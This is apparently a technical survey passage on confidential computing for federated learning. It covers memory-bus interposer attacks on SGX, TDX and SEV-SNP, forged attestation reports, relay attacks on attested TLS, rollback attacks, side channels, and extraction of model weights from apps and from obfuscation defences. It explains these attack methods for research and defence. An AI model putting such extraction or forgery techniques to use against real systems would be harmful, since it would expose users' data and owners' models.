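Someone who taps the memory bus, the wires between the processor and the memory chips, sees only an enclave's ciphertext. But current server chips use deterministic encryption. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the physical address and the value:

$$c = \mathrm{Enc}_K(\text{address}, \text{value})$$

Suppose an enclave stores three values in turn at one address, and an observer sees the ciphertexts 4F, B2 and 4F. The first and third values must be the same. If the program's published code shows that the first value is always 0, the third is 0 too. An observer who knows enough of the values can build a dictionary that translates ciphertexts back into data. TLS prevents this by including each record's position in the encryption, so identical records produce different ciphertexts.

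In principle, an enclave that loads successive updates into the same buffer could leak data this way. Most rows of an update to a keyboard model's embedding table are zero, so an observer who compared many clients would see the same ciphertext at a given address for most of them. The rows where a client's ciphertext differed would show which words that person had typed.

Intel's older version of SGX, for personal computers, changed an input to the cipher at every write, so the same value was encrypted differently each time. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has discontinued this version, partly for performance reasons. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) explains that the server version gave up this protection to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

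### Four attacks on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers published three interposer attacks in 2025 and a fourth in September 2026. In all four, the attacker needs physical access to install the board and also controls the server's software.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
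| Technologies affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Method | Reads ciphertext | Redirects memory addresses | Reads ciphertext | Discards writes |
| Cost | Second-hand electronics | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Effect on attestation | Exposes an SGX attestation key | Can expose SGX attestation keys | Exposes the key behind SGX and TDX reports | Forges TDX reports without stealing a key |

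WireTap builds a dictionary of ciphertexts. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same location, which lets the attacker read and change protected memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, suggests that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could use it without leaving a trace.

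Both attacks work only with DDR4 memory, which newer servers have replaced with DDR5. TEE.fail works with DDR5. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, cites a report that the attack takes three minutes and requires a compromised operating system kernel.

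Chuang and colleagues targeted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign a machine's SGX and TDX reports. To make a signature, an enclave calculates with a secret one-time number, a few bits at a time, and looks up the result for each group of bits in a small table. They recorded the ciphertexts as the enclave filled the table, then matched each later look-up to an entry. The matches from a single signature revealed the secret number and, from it, the key.

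AMD's newest server chips stop the hypervisor from reading a protected virtual machine's ciphertext, but someone monitoring the memory bus can still see it. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran in a protected virtual machine on these chips.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it, and doesn't read anything from the bus. The old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the protected machine continues with outdated data. SEV-SNP's safeguard against outdated data therefore fails against an attacker on the bus.

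On TDX, the researchers discarded the writes meant to clear a new page table, which tells a virtual machine where its memory is. The attacker's data stayed in the table and gave their virtual machine access to any physical address. They could then replace the virtual machine's recorded measurement with a trusted program's, and Intel's software signed the false report. The attack also worked in TDX's stronger integrity mode, although The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers read another machine's memory only in the default mode.

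### What one stolen key can do

A client that receives an attestation report can check which key signed it, but not whether a processor measured the program before the report was signed. With the key extracted in TEE.fail, an attacker can sign a report for any program on any computer, including one with no enclave. The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date, so clients had no reason to reject it.

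Suppose an operator that averages phones' updates in TDX enclaves extracts the attestation key from one of its machines. It can then forge a report that contains the measurement of the approved averaging program and its own public key. Phones accept the report and encrypt their updates with the operator's key. A transparency log doesn't expose the fraud, because the forged report identifies the same published program as an honest one would.

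Chuang and colleagues also bypassed the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which are needed to train large models. A GPU's report shows that a genuine chip is running in protected mode somewhere, and the program in the main processor's enclave is supposed to confirm that this GPU is doing the work. Once the researchers could forge the main processor's report, they presented a genuine GPU report from another computer and ran the work without any protection.

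The damage also depends on how many machines share a secret. In Secret, a blockchain network worth $57 million, every validator's enclave held the same master key, so extracting a private key from one enclave gave the researchers access to the whole network's confidential data. Keeping copies of Google's ledger in several enclaves protects its use counts, but if each copy holds the decryption keys, an attacker who can read memory needs to break into only one enclave.

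Attestation secrets can also leak without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack runs unauthorised code on the chip's security processor, then extracts the root seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The chip also uses its firmware version to derive these keys, so an attacker with the seed could probably sign reports claiming a version that fixes the flaw. A client that insists on the latest firmware would then accept a machine that was still vulnerable.

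### Outside the threat model

Chip makers reply that they never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by writing that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against attackers with physical access. It recommended its stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the DDR5 attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

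This is a fair account of what the companies had documented. But many customers use enclaves because they do not want to trust whoever holds the machine, and some blockchain networks accept any computer that presents a valid report.

Eichner and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their 2024 design for Google, but this requires more trust from Google's users than from an ordinary cloud customer. A hospital that rents a server can reasonably rely on the cloud company to guard the building. Google guards the building too, but it is also the company that the enclave is supposed to keep out. The design can still stop an intruder on the network or an employee with no access to the hardware. It offers much weaker protection if Google tampers with its own machines, whether by choice or under a court order.

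Some services now accept reports only from processors they know to be in secure locations. Intel points out that owners can help by identifying which machines they control, and *TEE Anchor* proposes having an organisation vouch for its machines across different makes of enclave. This would stop a stranger from using a key stolen from a computer at home, but it wouldn't protect users from the organisation that does the vouching.

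### Connecting to the wrong machine

A genuine attestation report from an intact enclave is useless if the client is connected to a different machine. Attested TLS is meant to prevent this by combining attestation with the handshake that starts an encrypted connection.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two versions of attested TLS, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft submitted to the IETF. Both replace the server's certificate with attestation evidence. The client learns what software the server runs but loses the usual proof of whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to another machine running the same approved program. The diversion may do no harm if that machine is secure, but the attacker can choose one with an interposer on its memory bus.

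Restoring the server's identity does not stop a relay attack, in which the client accepts a report from one machine while exchanging data with another. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, describe this problem in protocols that send the report during the handshake:

1. An enclave generates a temporary key pair for TLS, and its attestation report covers the public key.
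2. The attacker obtains the private key, for example because the enclave's software generated it from predictable random numbers.
3. The attacker answers the client's connection, presents the enclave's genuine report and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
4. The client accepts the report and sends its data over a connection that the attacker can read.

The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the report to the connection. These included adding random numbers from the client, the server's public key, and combinations of the two. None tied the report to the keys that encrypt the client's data.

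The recommended fix is to attest after the handshake, so that the enclave's report can cover a value derived from the connection's secret keys. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the enclave that use different keys, so the enclave's report would not match the client's connection.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected systems. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697* adds Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 and notes that the attacker must first extract the temporary key. The draft was withdrawn in July 2026. In September, Privasys, another affected company, switched to attestation after the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable that month. OffSeq's September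 27 notice, *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), suggests that version 1.16.0 fixes the flaw in Contrast.

Google's upload design relies less on a secure connection, because the phone encrypts its data with the ledger's attested public key. An attacker who intercepted the upload would still need the ledger's private key to read the data.

### Rollback and forking

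An enclave encrypts the state it saves to disk, but it can't verify that the operator later returns the newest copy. In a rollback attack, the operator restores an older copy. In a forking attack, the operator starts two enclaves from the same saved state and gives them different inputs, and neither enclave has any record of the other.

*DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an operator can use rollback to recover individual updates. Its example uses Krum, a defence against poisoning that selects the one update closest to its neighbours. The enclave releases that update as the round's result, but the operator doesn't know which client sent it. To find out, the operator rolls the enclave back and repeats the round, leaving out a different client each time. When the result changes, the missing client is the one that sent the update originally released. The operator then removes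 that client and repeats the process with the rest, until it has exposed many of the updates.

The operator also controls the enclave's network connection. If a system averages whatever updates arrive before a deadline and sets no minimum number, the operator can block every client but one and receive that client's update as the average. The operator can also distort the model by blocking selected clients. In one test, leaving out 25 of the 30 clients who had pictures of trucks produced a model that recognised trucks poorly.

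DIST-FL spreads the work over several servers with enclaves. The servers keep a shared record that they can add to but not rewrite. One server leads each round, and the others report which updates they received so that the leader can't ignore clients. Before averaging, the leader must collect reports from at least $f+1$ servers, where $f$ is the number that may be dishonest, so at least one report is honest. The leader adds only the encrypted average to the shared record, which avoids copying every client's update to every server.

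Wu and colleagues tested the system on 50 SGX machines in three data centres, with up to 3,400 clients. It matched the performance of a single enclave and handled six times as many updates in a given time as comparable systems. The protection still depends on who runs the servers, because a company that controls all of their network connections can block the same client everywhere.

#### Replaying correlated noise

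Rollback is especially dangerous for DP-FTRL, the algorithm that correlates its noise between rounds, because the server has to keep a record of earlier noise. Suppose the updates add up to $S_1$ in the first round and $S_2$ in the second. The enclave releases $S_1 + z_1$, and then $S_2 + z_2 - \tfrac12 z_1$. If the operator can repeat the second round thousands of times from the same saved state, with a fresh $z_2$ each time, the average result approaches $S_2 - \tfrac12 z_1$. Adding half of the first result removes the remaining noise:

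$$\left(S_2 - \tfrac12 z_1\right) + \tfrac12\left(S_1 + z_1\right) = S_2 + \tfrac12 S_1$$

The operator now has an exact combination of the two sums, although the enclave added the promised noise every time.

Takagi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, use a short-lived enclave on the server to produce proofs of what the server did, so the system doesn't rely on an enclave with a long-lived state. Some of the clients selected for training check the proofs. The researchers prove that this preserves differential privacy against a malicious server, and they measured a small constant overhead for clients in experiments. The system suits phones because it can continue when some of them drop out. An operator that invents clients could presumably use them to check the proofs too, so the checks depend on a reliable process for choosing clients.

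### Watching which memory a program uses

A side channel is an indirect source of information, such as the time a calculation takes or the memory it uses. The enclave's encryption hides the contents of memory but not which parts the program reads.

TDXRay is a set of tools that runs on the host and traces how a TDX virtual machine uses its memory. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* describes how it combines four techniques to follow memory accesses by page, usually 4,096 bytes, and by cache line, usually 64 bytes. Suppose a program in an enclave trains a keyboard model on someone's messages, and each word's row in the embedding table is 384 bytes. A page then holds about ten words, so an observer who sees which page the program reads can narrow the word down to about ten, and one who sees the cache lines can identify it.

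Noise in the finished model doesn't prevent this leak, because the program looks up the words before adding the noise. The program could keep the pattern constant by reading the whole table for every word, but this would be slow. AMD considers TDXRay's techniques known and outside the threat model of its own chips, and advises developers to use code whose timing does not depend on secret data.

In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) cite the TDXRay and SNPeek studies as examples of side channels that can break the guarantees of an enclave or of a program inside it. They expect researchers to find more. A design that will be in use for years should therefore allow for the possibility that someone can read the enclave's contents.

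### An enclave with nothing to steal

One way to do this is to keep secrets out of the enclave and use it only to prove that a computation was correct. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) calls this an exclave. The system is for organisations that train a model together and want evidence that everyone followed the agreed procedure. For example, a hospital might have promised to remove patients' names before training, or a bank might be tempted to train on only part of its data.

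An ordinary attestation report shows which program started but not what it did afterwards. An exclave instead produces a signed record of every step, with hashes of the input data, the code and the output. The output hash of one step must match the input hash of the next. An auditor can follow these links from the original datasets to the finished model and find any step that a participant skipped or changed.

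The exclave's software holds no passwords, encryption keys or attestation keys, so someone who reads its memory can't forge a record. The hardware keeps the signing key where software cannot reach it. In tests with models including BERT and GPT-2, training with exclaves took less than 10% longer than training without them.

This would withstand an attack that reads a key from an enclave's memory, as TEE.fail did on Intel's chips, but not one that extracts a key from the hardware itself, as the attack on EPYC Milan did. An attack like DDRop is also a threat because it changes what a program reads from memory.

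Exclaves do not hide updates from the server, so organisations that want to hide them need another method, such as secure aggregation. The exclaves could then show that each organisation had computed its update honestly, which is hard to check when updates are masked.

### Secure aggregation inside an enclave

In May 2026, Google announced a system that runs secure aggregation inside an enclave. It is first being used for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps phones detect unwanted content. Google wants to know how often the service's warnings are right without collecting the content that triggered them.

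As in Willow, each phone sends a single encrypted message, and a committee helps the server decrypt only the total. Here the committee consists of other phones, and the total includes noise for differential privacy. Unlike in Google's earlier enclave systems, individual contributions stay encrypted even inside the enclave, which mainly proves that the server runs the published code.

To get one phone's contribution, an attacker now has to get past the enclave and also either break the lattice-based encryption or get help from enough committee members. The table compares what happens in each of the three uses of enclaves when a single part fails.

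| What fails | Enclave that decrypts updates | Exclave | Secure aggregation inside an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the protected memory | Individual updates are exposed | No keys are exposed | The attacker sees encrypted contributions and the noisy total |
| Someone forges attestation reports | Clients send readable updates to a fake enclave | False claims about training can pass an audit | Contributions stay encrypted, but nobody can verify the server's program |
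| Committee members help the operator | Not applicable | Not applicable | The enclave still has to release the contributions |

Forged reports remain a concern even with both layers. An operator that could run a different program could mix one phone's report with reports from invented phones, or try to fill the committee with its own devices. The user would then depend on the committee's checks and on noise that the operator could not remove. Gascón and Raykova write that clients serve on committees infrequently and according to their availability, but they don't explain how the system confirms that those clients are real users' phones. A company that could both break the enclave and choose the committee could defeat both layers by itself.

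The second layer also works only for sums. Google's newer system for training Gboard models computes gradients inside the enclave, so it needs readable text there. The phones could compute the updates themselves and send them through secure aggregation, but then they would again have to do the work that the newer system spares them. Gascón and Raykova say they are looking for ways to support more kinds of computation. For now, only the enclave hides the users' training text from the operator.

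## Hiding the model from the people whose devices run it

A company that wants to hide its model from users faces the reverse of the problem that server enclaves address. The user has a big advantage because the model runs on their own machine. A phone needs the weights in a usable form to run the model, and someone with full control of the phone can read anything its ordinary software can read.

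Ordinary federated learning does not hide the model from device owners, because the server sends the whole model to every client, as Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) note in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*. A company that ships a finished model inside an app has the same problem. Every customer gets the same weights, so a thief needs to extract them from only one phone, which can be the thief's own.

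### Taking models out of apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that contained models. About 600 of these (41%) left the models unencrypted, so anyone could unpack the app and copy the file. The file is often easy to find because thieves can search for standard file endings such as .tflite, as *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains.

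Many of the encrypted models were not much safer, because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. Sun, Sun and colleagues traced running apps to find the decrypted weights in memory, then copied them.

DeMistify, a tool that Ren and colleagues published in 2024, automates model theft. It analyses an app's code to find the parts that load and call the model, then monitors them as they run. The researchers reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 apps (83%).

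A more recent test used THEMIS, a tool that marks models so that owners can recognise stolen copies. To do this, it has to extract a read-only model from a finished app, build a writable copy and change some of the weights. Huang and colleagues report that it succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play and failed on apps that resisted repackaging or decrypted their models in unfamiliar ways. These figures come from different selections of apps, so they don't show whether protection has improved since 2021, but outsiders can evidently still extract models from most of the apps they try.

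Developers can scramble a model's structure and weights in software. With one such tool, DynaMO, an attack extracted 52.5% of the weights instead of 98.8%, and memory use rose by 28%. But the app must still produce the right answers, so it has to recombine the hidden information somewhere while the model runs.

### Where Core ML encryption ends

Core ML, Apple's framework for running models in apps, lets developers encrypt a model before they ship it. The developer creates a key with Apple's programming tools, and Apple stores the key on its servers. When the app first loads the model, the phone needs an internet connection to fetch the key, which it then stores securely for later use. Core ML decrypts the model in memory without writing the readable version to disk.

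Encryption stops someone who unpacks the app or copies its files from a backup. It also makes theft harder for an ordinary iPhone owner, because iOS does not let users read an app's memory. An attacker who has broken those restrictions on their own phone can search the app's memory for the decrypted weights, as researchers did on Android.

### Running the whole model in a phone's enclave

Many phones have Arm TrustZone, an enclave technology that divides the processor into a normal world, which runs apps and the main operating system, and a secure world, whose memory the normal world cannot read. The company can send the weights encrypted and have the secure world decrypt them.

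Speed and memory are the main obstacles. Enclaves on personal devices often have no more than 128 megabytes of protected memory, while a language model with 7 billion weights takes 3.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. Enclaves also usually can't use the graphics processor (GPU) or the phone's AI accelerator. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports a slowdown of up to 50 times, and *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 112 times on the models and hardware it tested.

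Newer designs bring the accelerator into the protected area. *ASGARD* (2025) does this with a protected virtual machine and reports almost no slowdown. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs an entire language model in TrustZone. It decrypts weights while it computes, enlarges the secure memory when necessary and includes a small accelerator driver. According to Huang and colleagues, it lengthened the wait for the first token by 5% to 28% and slowed later tokens by less than 5%.

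Overheads this low leave little reason to keep any of the model outside the enclave. But Huang and colleagues note that phones still lack a widely adopted system of this kind that works across different models and chips. Most research has therefore tried to use the fast, unprotected processor without revealing the model.

### Keeping only the sensitive part inside

One compromise is to put part of the model in the enclave and run the rest on the GPU. Zhang and colleagues tested five versions of this. In their tests, the attacker copied all the exposed weights, filled in the hidden ones with weights from a public model of the same design, and trained the result on the protected model's answers to a small number of queries, less than 1% of the size of the original training set.

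The table shows how accurate the stolen copy was for one image classifier, ResNet18, on a test with 100 kinds of object.

| What the enclave protects | Design | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 81.6% |
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 70.1% |
| The first four layers | Serdab | 78.0% |
| The largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 74.8% |
| A random 20% of layers | SOTER | 79.3% |
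| The steps between weight layers, with the weights disguised outside | ShadowNet | 78.5% |
| All privately trained weights | TEESlice | 10.9% |
| The whole model | None | 15.4% |

The stolen copies also helped attackers infer whether an example was in the training set. With the copy taken from ShadowNet, an attacker was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Putting more layers inside the enclave helps, but the researchers found no reliable rule for how many are enough. When they protected the last layers of another classifier, two datasets required the entire model to be inside, while two others required only 39% of the computation to be there.

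This happens because private training changes weights throughout the model. Zhang and colleagues instead propose TEESlice, which divides the model before training. A public model runs unchanged outside the enclave, and the company trains only small added pieces, which stay inside it. A thief who copies everything outside the enclave gets only weights that were already public. Over 12 tests, a copy stolen from TEESlice was on average 1.23 times as accurate as one stolen from a fully protected model, compared with 3.76 to 4.28 times for the other designs. However, a company can't apply TEESlice to a model it has already trained in the usual way.

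Two later systems protect less in order to run faster. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model whose private training is all in small LoRA add-ons, but keeps only the most sensitive of these in the enclave, so some privately trained weights are exposed again.

*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) chooses which individual blocks of weights to protect by estimating how much each would help a thief. It simulates a theft and protects enough blocks to keep the stolen copy within about one percentage point of one taken from a fully protected model. It was on average 5.85 times as fast as designs that protect every layer, and up to 25.35 times as fast. Its security depends on how well the simulated theft represents a real one, and protecting those blocks might not stop a better attack.

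### Disguising the weights

The other compromise is to change the weights before giving them to the GPU and to correct the results in the enclave. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (2, 1), \qquad xW = (4, 7)$$

The enclave swaps the columns, then doubles the new first column and triples the second. The GPU receives only the disguised matrix:

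$$\tilde W = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 \\ 2 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x\tilde W = (14, 12)$$

The enclave divides the results by 2 and 3 to get $(7, 4)$, then swaps them to recover $(4, 7)$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the GPU does a million multiplications and the enclave does about a thousand.

The corrected results also have to stay hidden. If the phone's owner could enter $(1, 0)$ and see the corrected output $(1, 3)$, they would learn the first row of $W$. So the enclave usually computes the next non-linear step itself and hides the numbers it sends to the following layer.

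ShadowNet, a 2023 method for protecting image models on phones, combines this kind of shuffling and scaling with masking. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of its disguised weights.

### Why a public base model helps the thief

Companies usually fine-tune a public model on private data instead of training a large one from scratch. Fine-tuning leaves most columns of the weight matrices pointing in nearly the same direction as before. Shuffling the columns or multiplying them by positive numbers changes their order or length but not their direction.

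Suppose the public model's columns are $(1.1, 1.9)$ and $(2.9, 1.2)$. The disguised column $(3, 6)$ is within 4° of the first and more than 40° from the second, so the thief knows which one it came from. Shrinking it to the length of that public column gives $(0.98, 1.96)$, very close to the secret column $(1, 2)$. The same method turns the disguised column $(6, 2)$ into $(2.98, 0.99)$; the secret column is $(3, 1)$.

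Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced this attack, ArrowMatch, in *Game of Arrows*. After matching the columns, it adjusts their lengths by training on a small amount of data labelled by the protected model. The researchers tested it on five disguises, with models including BERT and GPT-2. The stolen models performed 1.67 times as well as those from an attacker who could only query the model, compared with 1.70 times for models stolen with no protection in place.

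An older version of the company's own model could probably serve as the reference too, so disguising the weights now may achieve little if the company has already sent every client a similar version in readable form.

#### Turning the columns

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the columns' directions. It picks one secret vector $v$ and adds a different multiple of it to each column $w_i$ before shuffling:

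$$\bar w_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

The enclave can correct the results cheaply because it needs to multiply the input by only one extra vector.

This defence stopped ArrowMatch, but in August 2026 Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke it in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. All the disguised columns contain some of the same $v$, so a standard matrix calculation can find its direction. The attacker removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns and compares what remains. A column with hundreds of entries loses only one dimension, which leaves more than enough to match the disguised columns to the public ones.

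The attack correctly matched at least 99.92% of the columns in every test without querying the protected model. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs. With 512 secret vectors instead of one, the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns, but the recovered model agreed with the original only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing on this two-answer task. The extra vectors therefore protected the model's function, but they greatly increased the enclave's workload.

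*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports related weaknesses in ArrowCloak and two other designs, TSQP and LoRO. LoRO had looked attractive because it took only 1.49 times as long as unprotected inference. Many such systems change the disguise every few rounds so that a thief can't study any one disguise for long. But Zhou and colleagues compared several disguised versions of the same weights to work out what had been added to them.

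They also propose a stronger disguise, which reduced their attack's success to about that of an attacker who can only query the model. They tested it only against the original attack, not one adapted to the new defence, and do not claim that it is secure in general.

### Saving work by reusing noise

A completely random mask $R$ would hide the weights well but save the enclave no work. The GPU would compute $x(W + R)$, and the enclave would subtract $xR$. Zhou and colleagues point out that computing $xR$ takes as much work as computing $xW$ directly.

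Designs that hide a layer's input have the same problem. The enclave adds random noise $m$ to the input and later subtracts the noise's effect, $mW$. To avoid calculating $mW$ every time, some systems prepare a few noise vectors and their effects in advance, then mix them in random proportions. The mixtures differ each time, but they all lie in the small space spanned by the original vectors.

In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) show that an attacker can identify this space after observing enough masked inputs. They used the space to recover the secret shuffling in a design called TransLinkGuard, and then the weights. The attack took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, and the researchers report that it scales to models with 405 billion weights. It works even if the enclave is perfect. It also needs no public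 base model, so training a model from scratch would not prevent it.

### Designs that come with a proof

Liu and colleagues identify a flaw in the ArrowCloak designers' argument that undoing it is as hard as Learning with Errors, a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be difficult. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. The designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble the lattice problem, and the resulting numbers don't have the distribution that the hardness assumption requires.

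Amulet, which Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Amulet*, has a more ambitious proof. It mixes all the rows and columns with secret random matrices instead of just shuffling and scaling them. For a simple layer, the GPU receives

$$\tilde X = P X Q_0, \qquad \tilde W = Q_0^{-1} W Q_1$$

and multiplies them to get $P(XW)Q_1$. The masks $Q_0$ and $Q_0^{-1}$ cancel, and the next layer can use the masked result directly. Amulet also has a way to carry out non-linear steps on masked numbers, so the GPU can run the whole model and return to the enclave only at the end.

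In tests on a laptop, this method took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected GPU inference and was eight to nine times as fast as running everything in the enclave. It can also use a lot of storage. One image model grew from 223 to 677 megabytes. The enclave has to prepare new random material for every inference, which took 0.7 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. It can prepare this material while the device is idle, but a chatbot runs its model once per token and could use up the supply quickly.

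Mao and colleagues prove that the phone's owner learns nothing about a layer's weights from the masked data, however many queries they make. The proof assumes that the masks are secret, independent and uniformly random among invertible matrices, and that the enclave leaks nothing. Mao and colleagues prove this for one layer at a time, then argue that the whole model is equally safe.

Their formulas for attention layers contradict this. Amulet disguises two of the weight matrices in such a layer, $W_v$ and $W_o$, as $N^{-1}W_vS$ and $S^{-1}W_oN$. The phone's owner can multiply the disguised matrices together:

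$$(N^{-1} W_v S)(S^{-1} W_o N) = N^{-1} (W_v W_o) N$$

The mask $S$ cancels out of the product, and the remaining masks cannot change the product's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that partly describes what a matrix does. The device's owner can therefore calculate the eigenvalues of $W_vW_o$ exactly. The eigenvalues alone don't reveal the weights, but they leak some information, which the proof was supposed to rule out, and a thief could compare them with those of a public model.

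The argument for TEESlice's security is simpler because the weights outside its enclave contain nothing private. But TEESlice must also hide the data that passes between the enclave and the GPU, without reusing noise in the way that Saini and colleagues exploited. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues), a 2026 design, describes earlier work as a choice between slow schemes with guarantees and fast, insecure ones.

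Even with a correct proof about the masks, an attacker could still target the enclave itself. Most of these studies exclude side channels or hardware attacks, but the adversary here has the device at home and can take as long as they like. Mao and colleagues cite HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that steals weights from enclave-protected models by observing their ciphertext.

### Hiding weights during training

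Almost all of this research concerns trained models that only answer queries. Huang and colleagues find that the work they survey does not explore the security of training on phones. A method for disguising the weights during training would have to work while clients compute gradients and the weights change every round, and still let the server combine the updates. NOMAI, a protocol by Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, is one of the few designed to hide the weights from clients during training.

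A company can also move training off the devices, as Google's newer system for Gboard does, so that phones no longer need the intermediate weights. But the phones still have to run the finished keyboard model.

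## Hiding the model from the server that holds it

Sometimes the model must be kept secret from the server itself. A group of banks might train a fraud detector together and hire an outside company to average their updates, or an AI developer might run a finished model on a cloud company's machines. The banks' server only has to add numbers, which it can do with moderate overhead and without being able to read them. The developer's server has to run the whole model, and this is so much harder to do on encrypted data that developers rely on enclaves instead.

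### Why secure aggregation gives the model away

Secure aggregation hides each bank's update from the server but reveals the sum. If the banks send their trained weights, the server divides the sum by the number of banks to get the new model. If they send only the changes to the weights, the server learns how the model changes each round and can compute every later version from one leaked copy.

The banks therefore need the server to add their numbers without learning the total. They can use encryption that allows addition, or they can change secure aggregation so that only they can remove the masks.

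### Adding numbers under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in IoT Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure for federated learning, in which clients encrypt their updates, the server combines the ciphertexts, and the clients decrypt the result. An additively homomorphic scheme, which supports only addition, is enough for this.

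Pascal Paillier's scheme from 1999 is a well-known example. Its public key $n$ is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a number $m$, a client picks a random $r$ that shares no factor with $n$ and computes

$$c = (1 + mn)\, r^n \bmod n^2$$

Take $n = 3 \times 5 = 15$, so that $n^2 = 225$. One client encrypts 2 using $r = 2$, and another encrypts 3 using $r = 4$:

$$31 \times 2^{15} \equiv 158, \qquad 46 \times 4^{15} \equiv 154 \pmod{225}$$

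The server multiplies the two ciphertexts and gets 24,332, which is 32 modulo 225. This is an encryption of 5, because multiplying the first factors adds the messages:

$$(1 + 2n)(1 + 3n) = 1 + 5n + 6n^2 \equiv 1 + 5n \pmod{n^2}$$

Anyone who knows the two primes can calculate a private exponent, here 16. Raising the ciphertext to that power turns the random factor into 1 and leaves $1 + mn$ unchanged. Since $32^{16} \equiv 76$, the clients compute $(76 - 1)/15$ and get 5.

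An $n$ of 15 is easy to factor, so real systems use an $n$ of at least 2,048 bits. A large quantum computer could factor that too, and a server that had kept the ciphertexts could then read the model. Many newer schemes use lattices instead.

### Who holds the key

In the simplest arrangement, all the clients share one private key. If any client gives it to the server, the server can decrypt the model and every individual update it has received.

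A threshold key splits this power among several parties. In the toy example, two clients could hold 7 and 9, which add up to the private exponent 16. The first computes $32^7 \equiv 68$ and the second computes $32^9 \equiv 107$. The product $68 \times 107$ is 76 modulo 225, which gives 5 as before. Neither client can decrypt alone. Other versions let any $t$ of the clients decrypt, so the group can continue when someone is offline.

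Sharing a decrypted result can expose the secret key in some lattice schemes. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) cites such an attack on encryption for approximate numbers, the kind that suits machine learning best. The decrypted result contains a trace of the encryption's random error, which someone who also has the ciphertext can use to calculate the key. The usual remedy is to add fresh noise to the result before sharing it.

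A threshold key protects the updates much better than it protects the model. Clients normally need readable weights to train, so any one client can send the server a copy.

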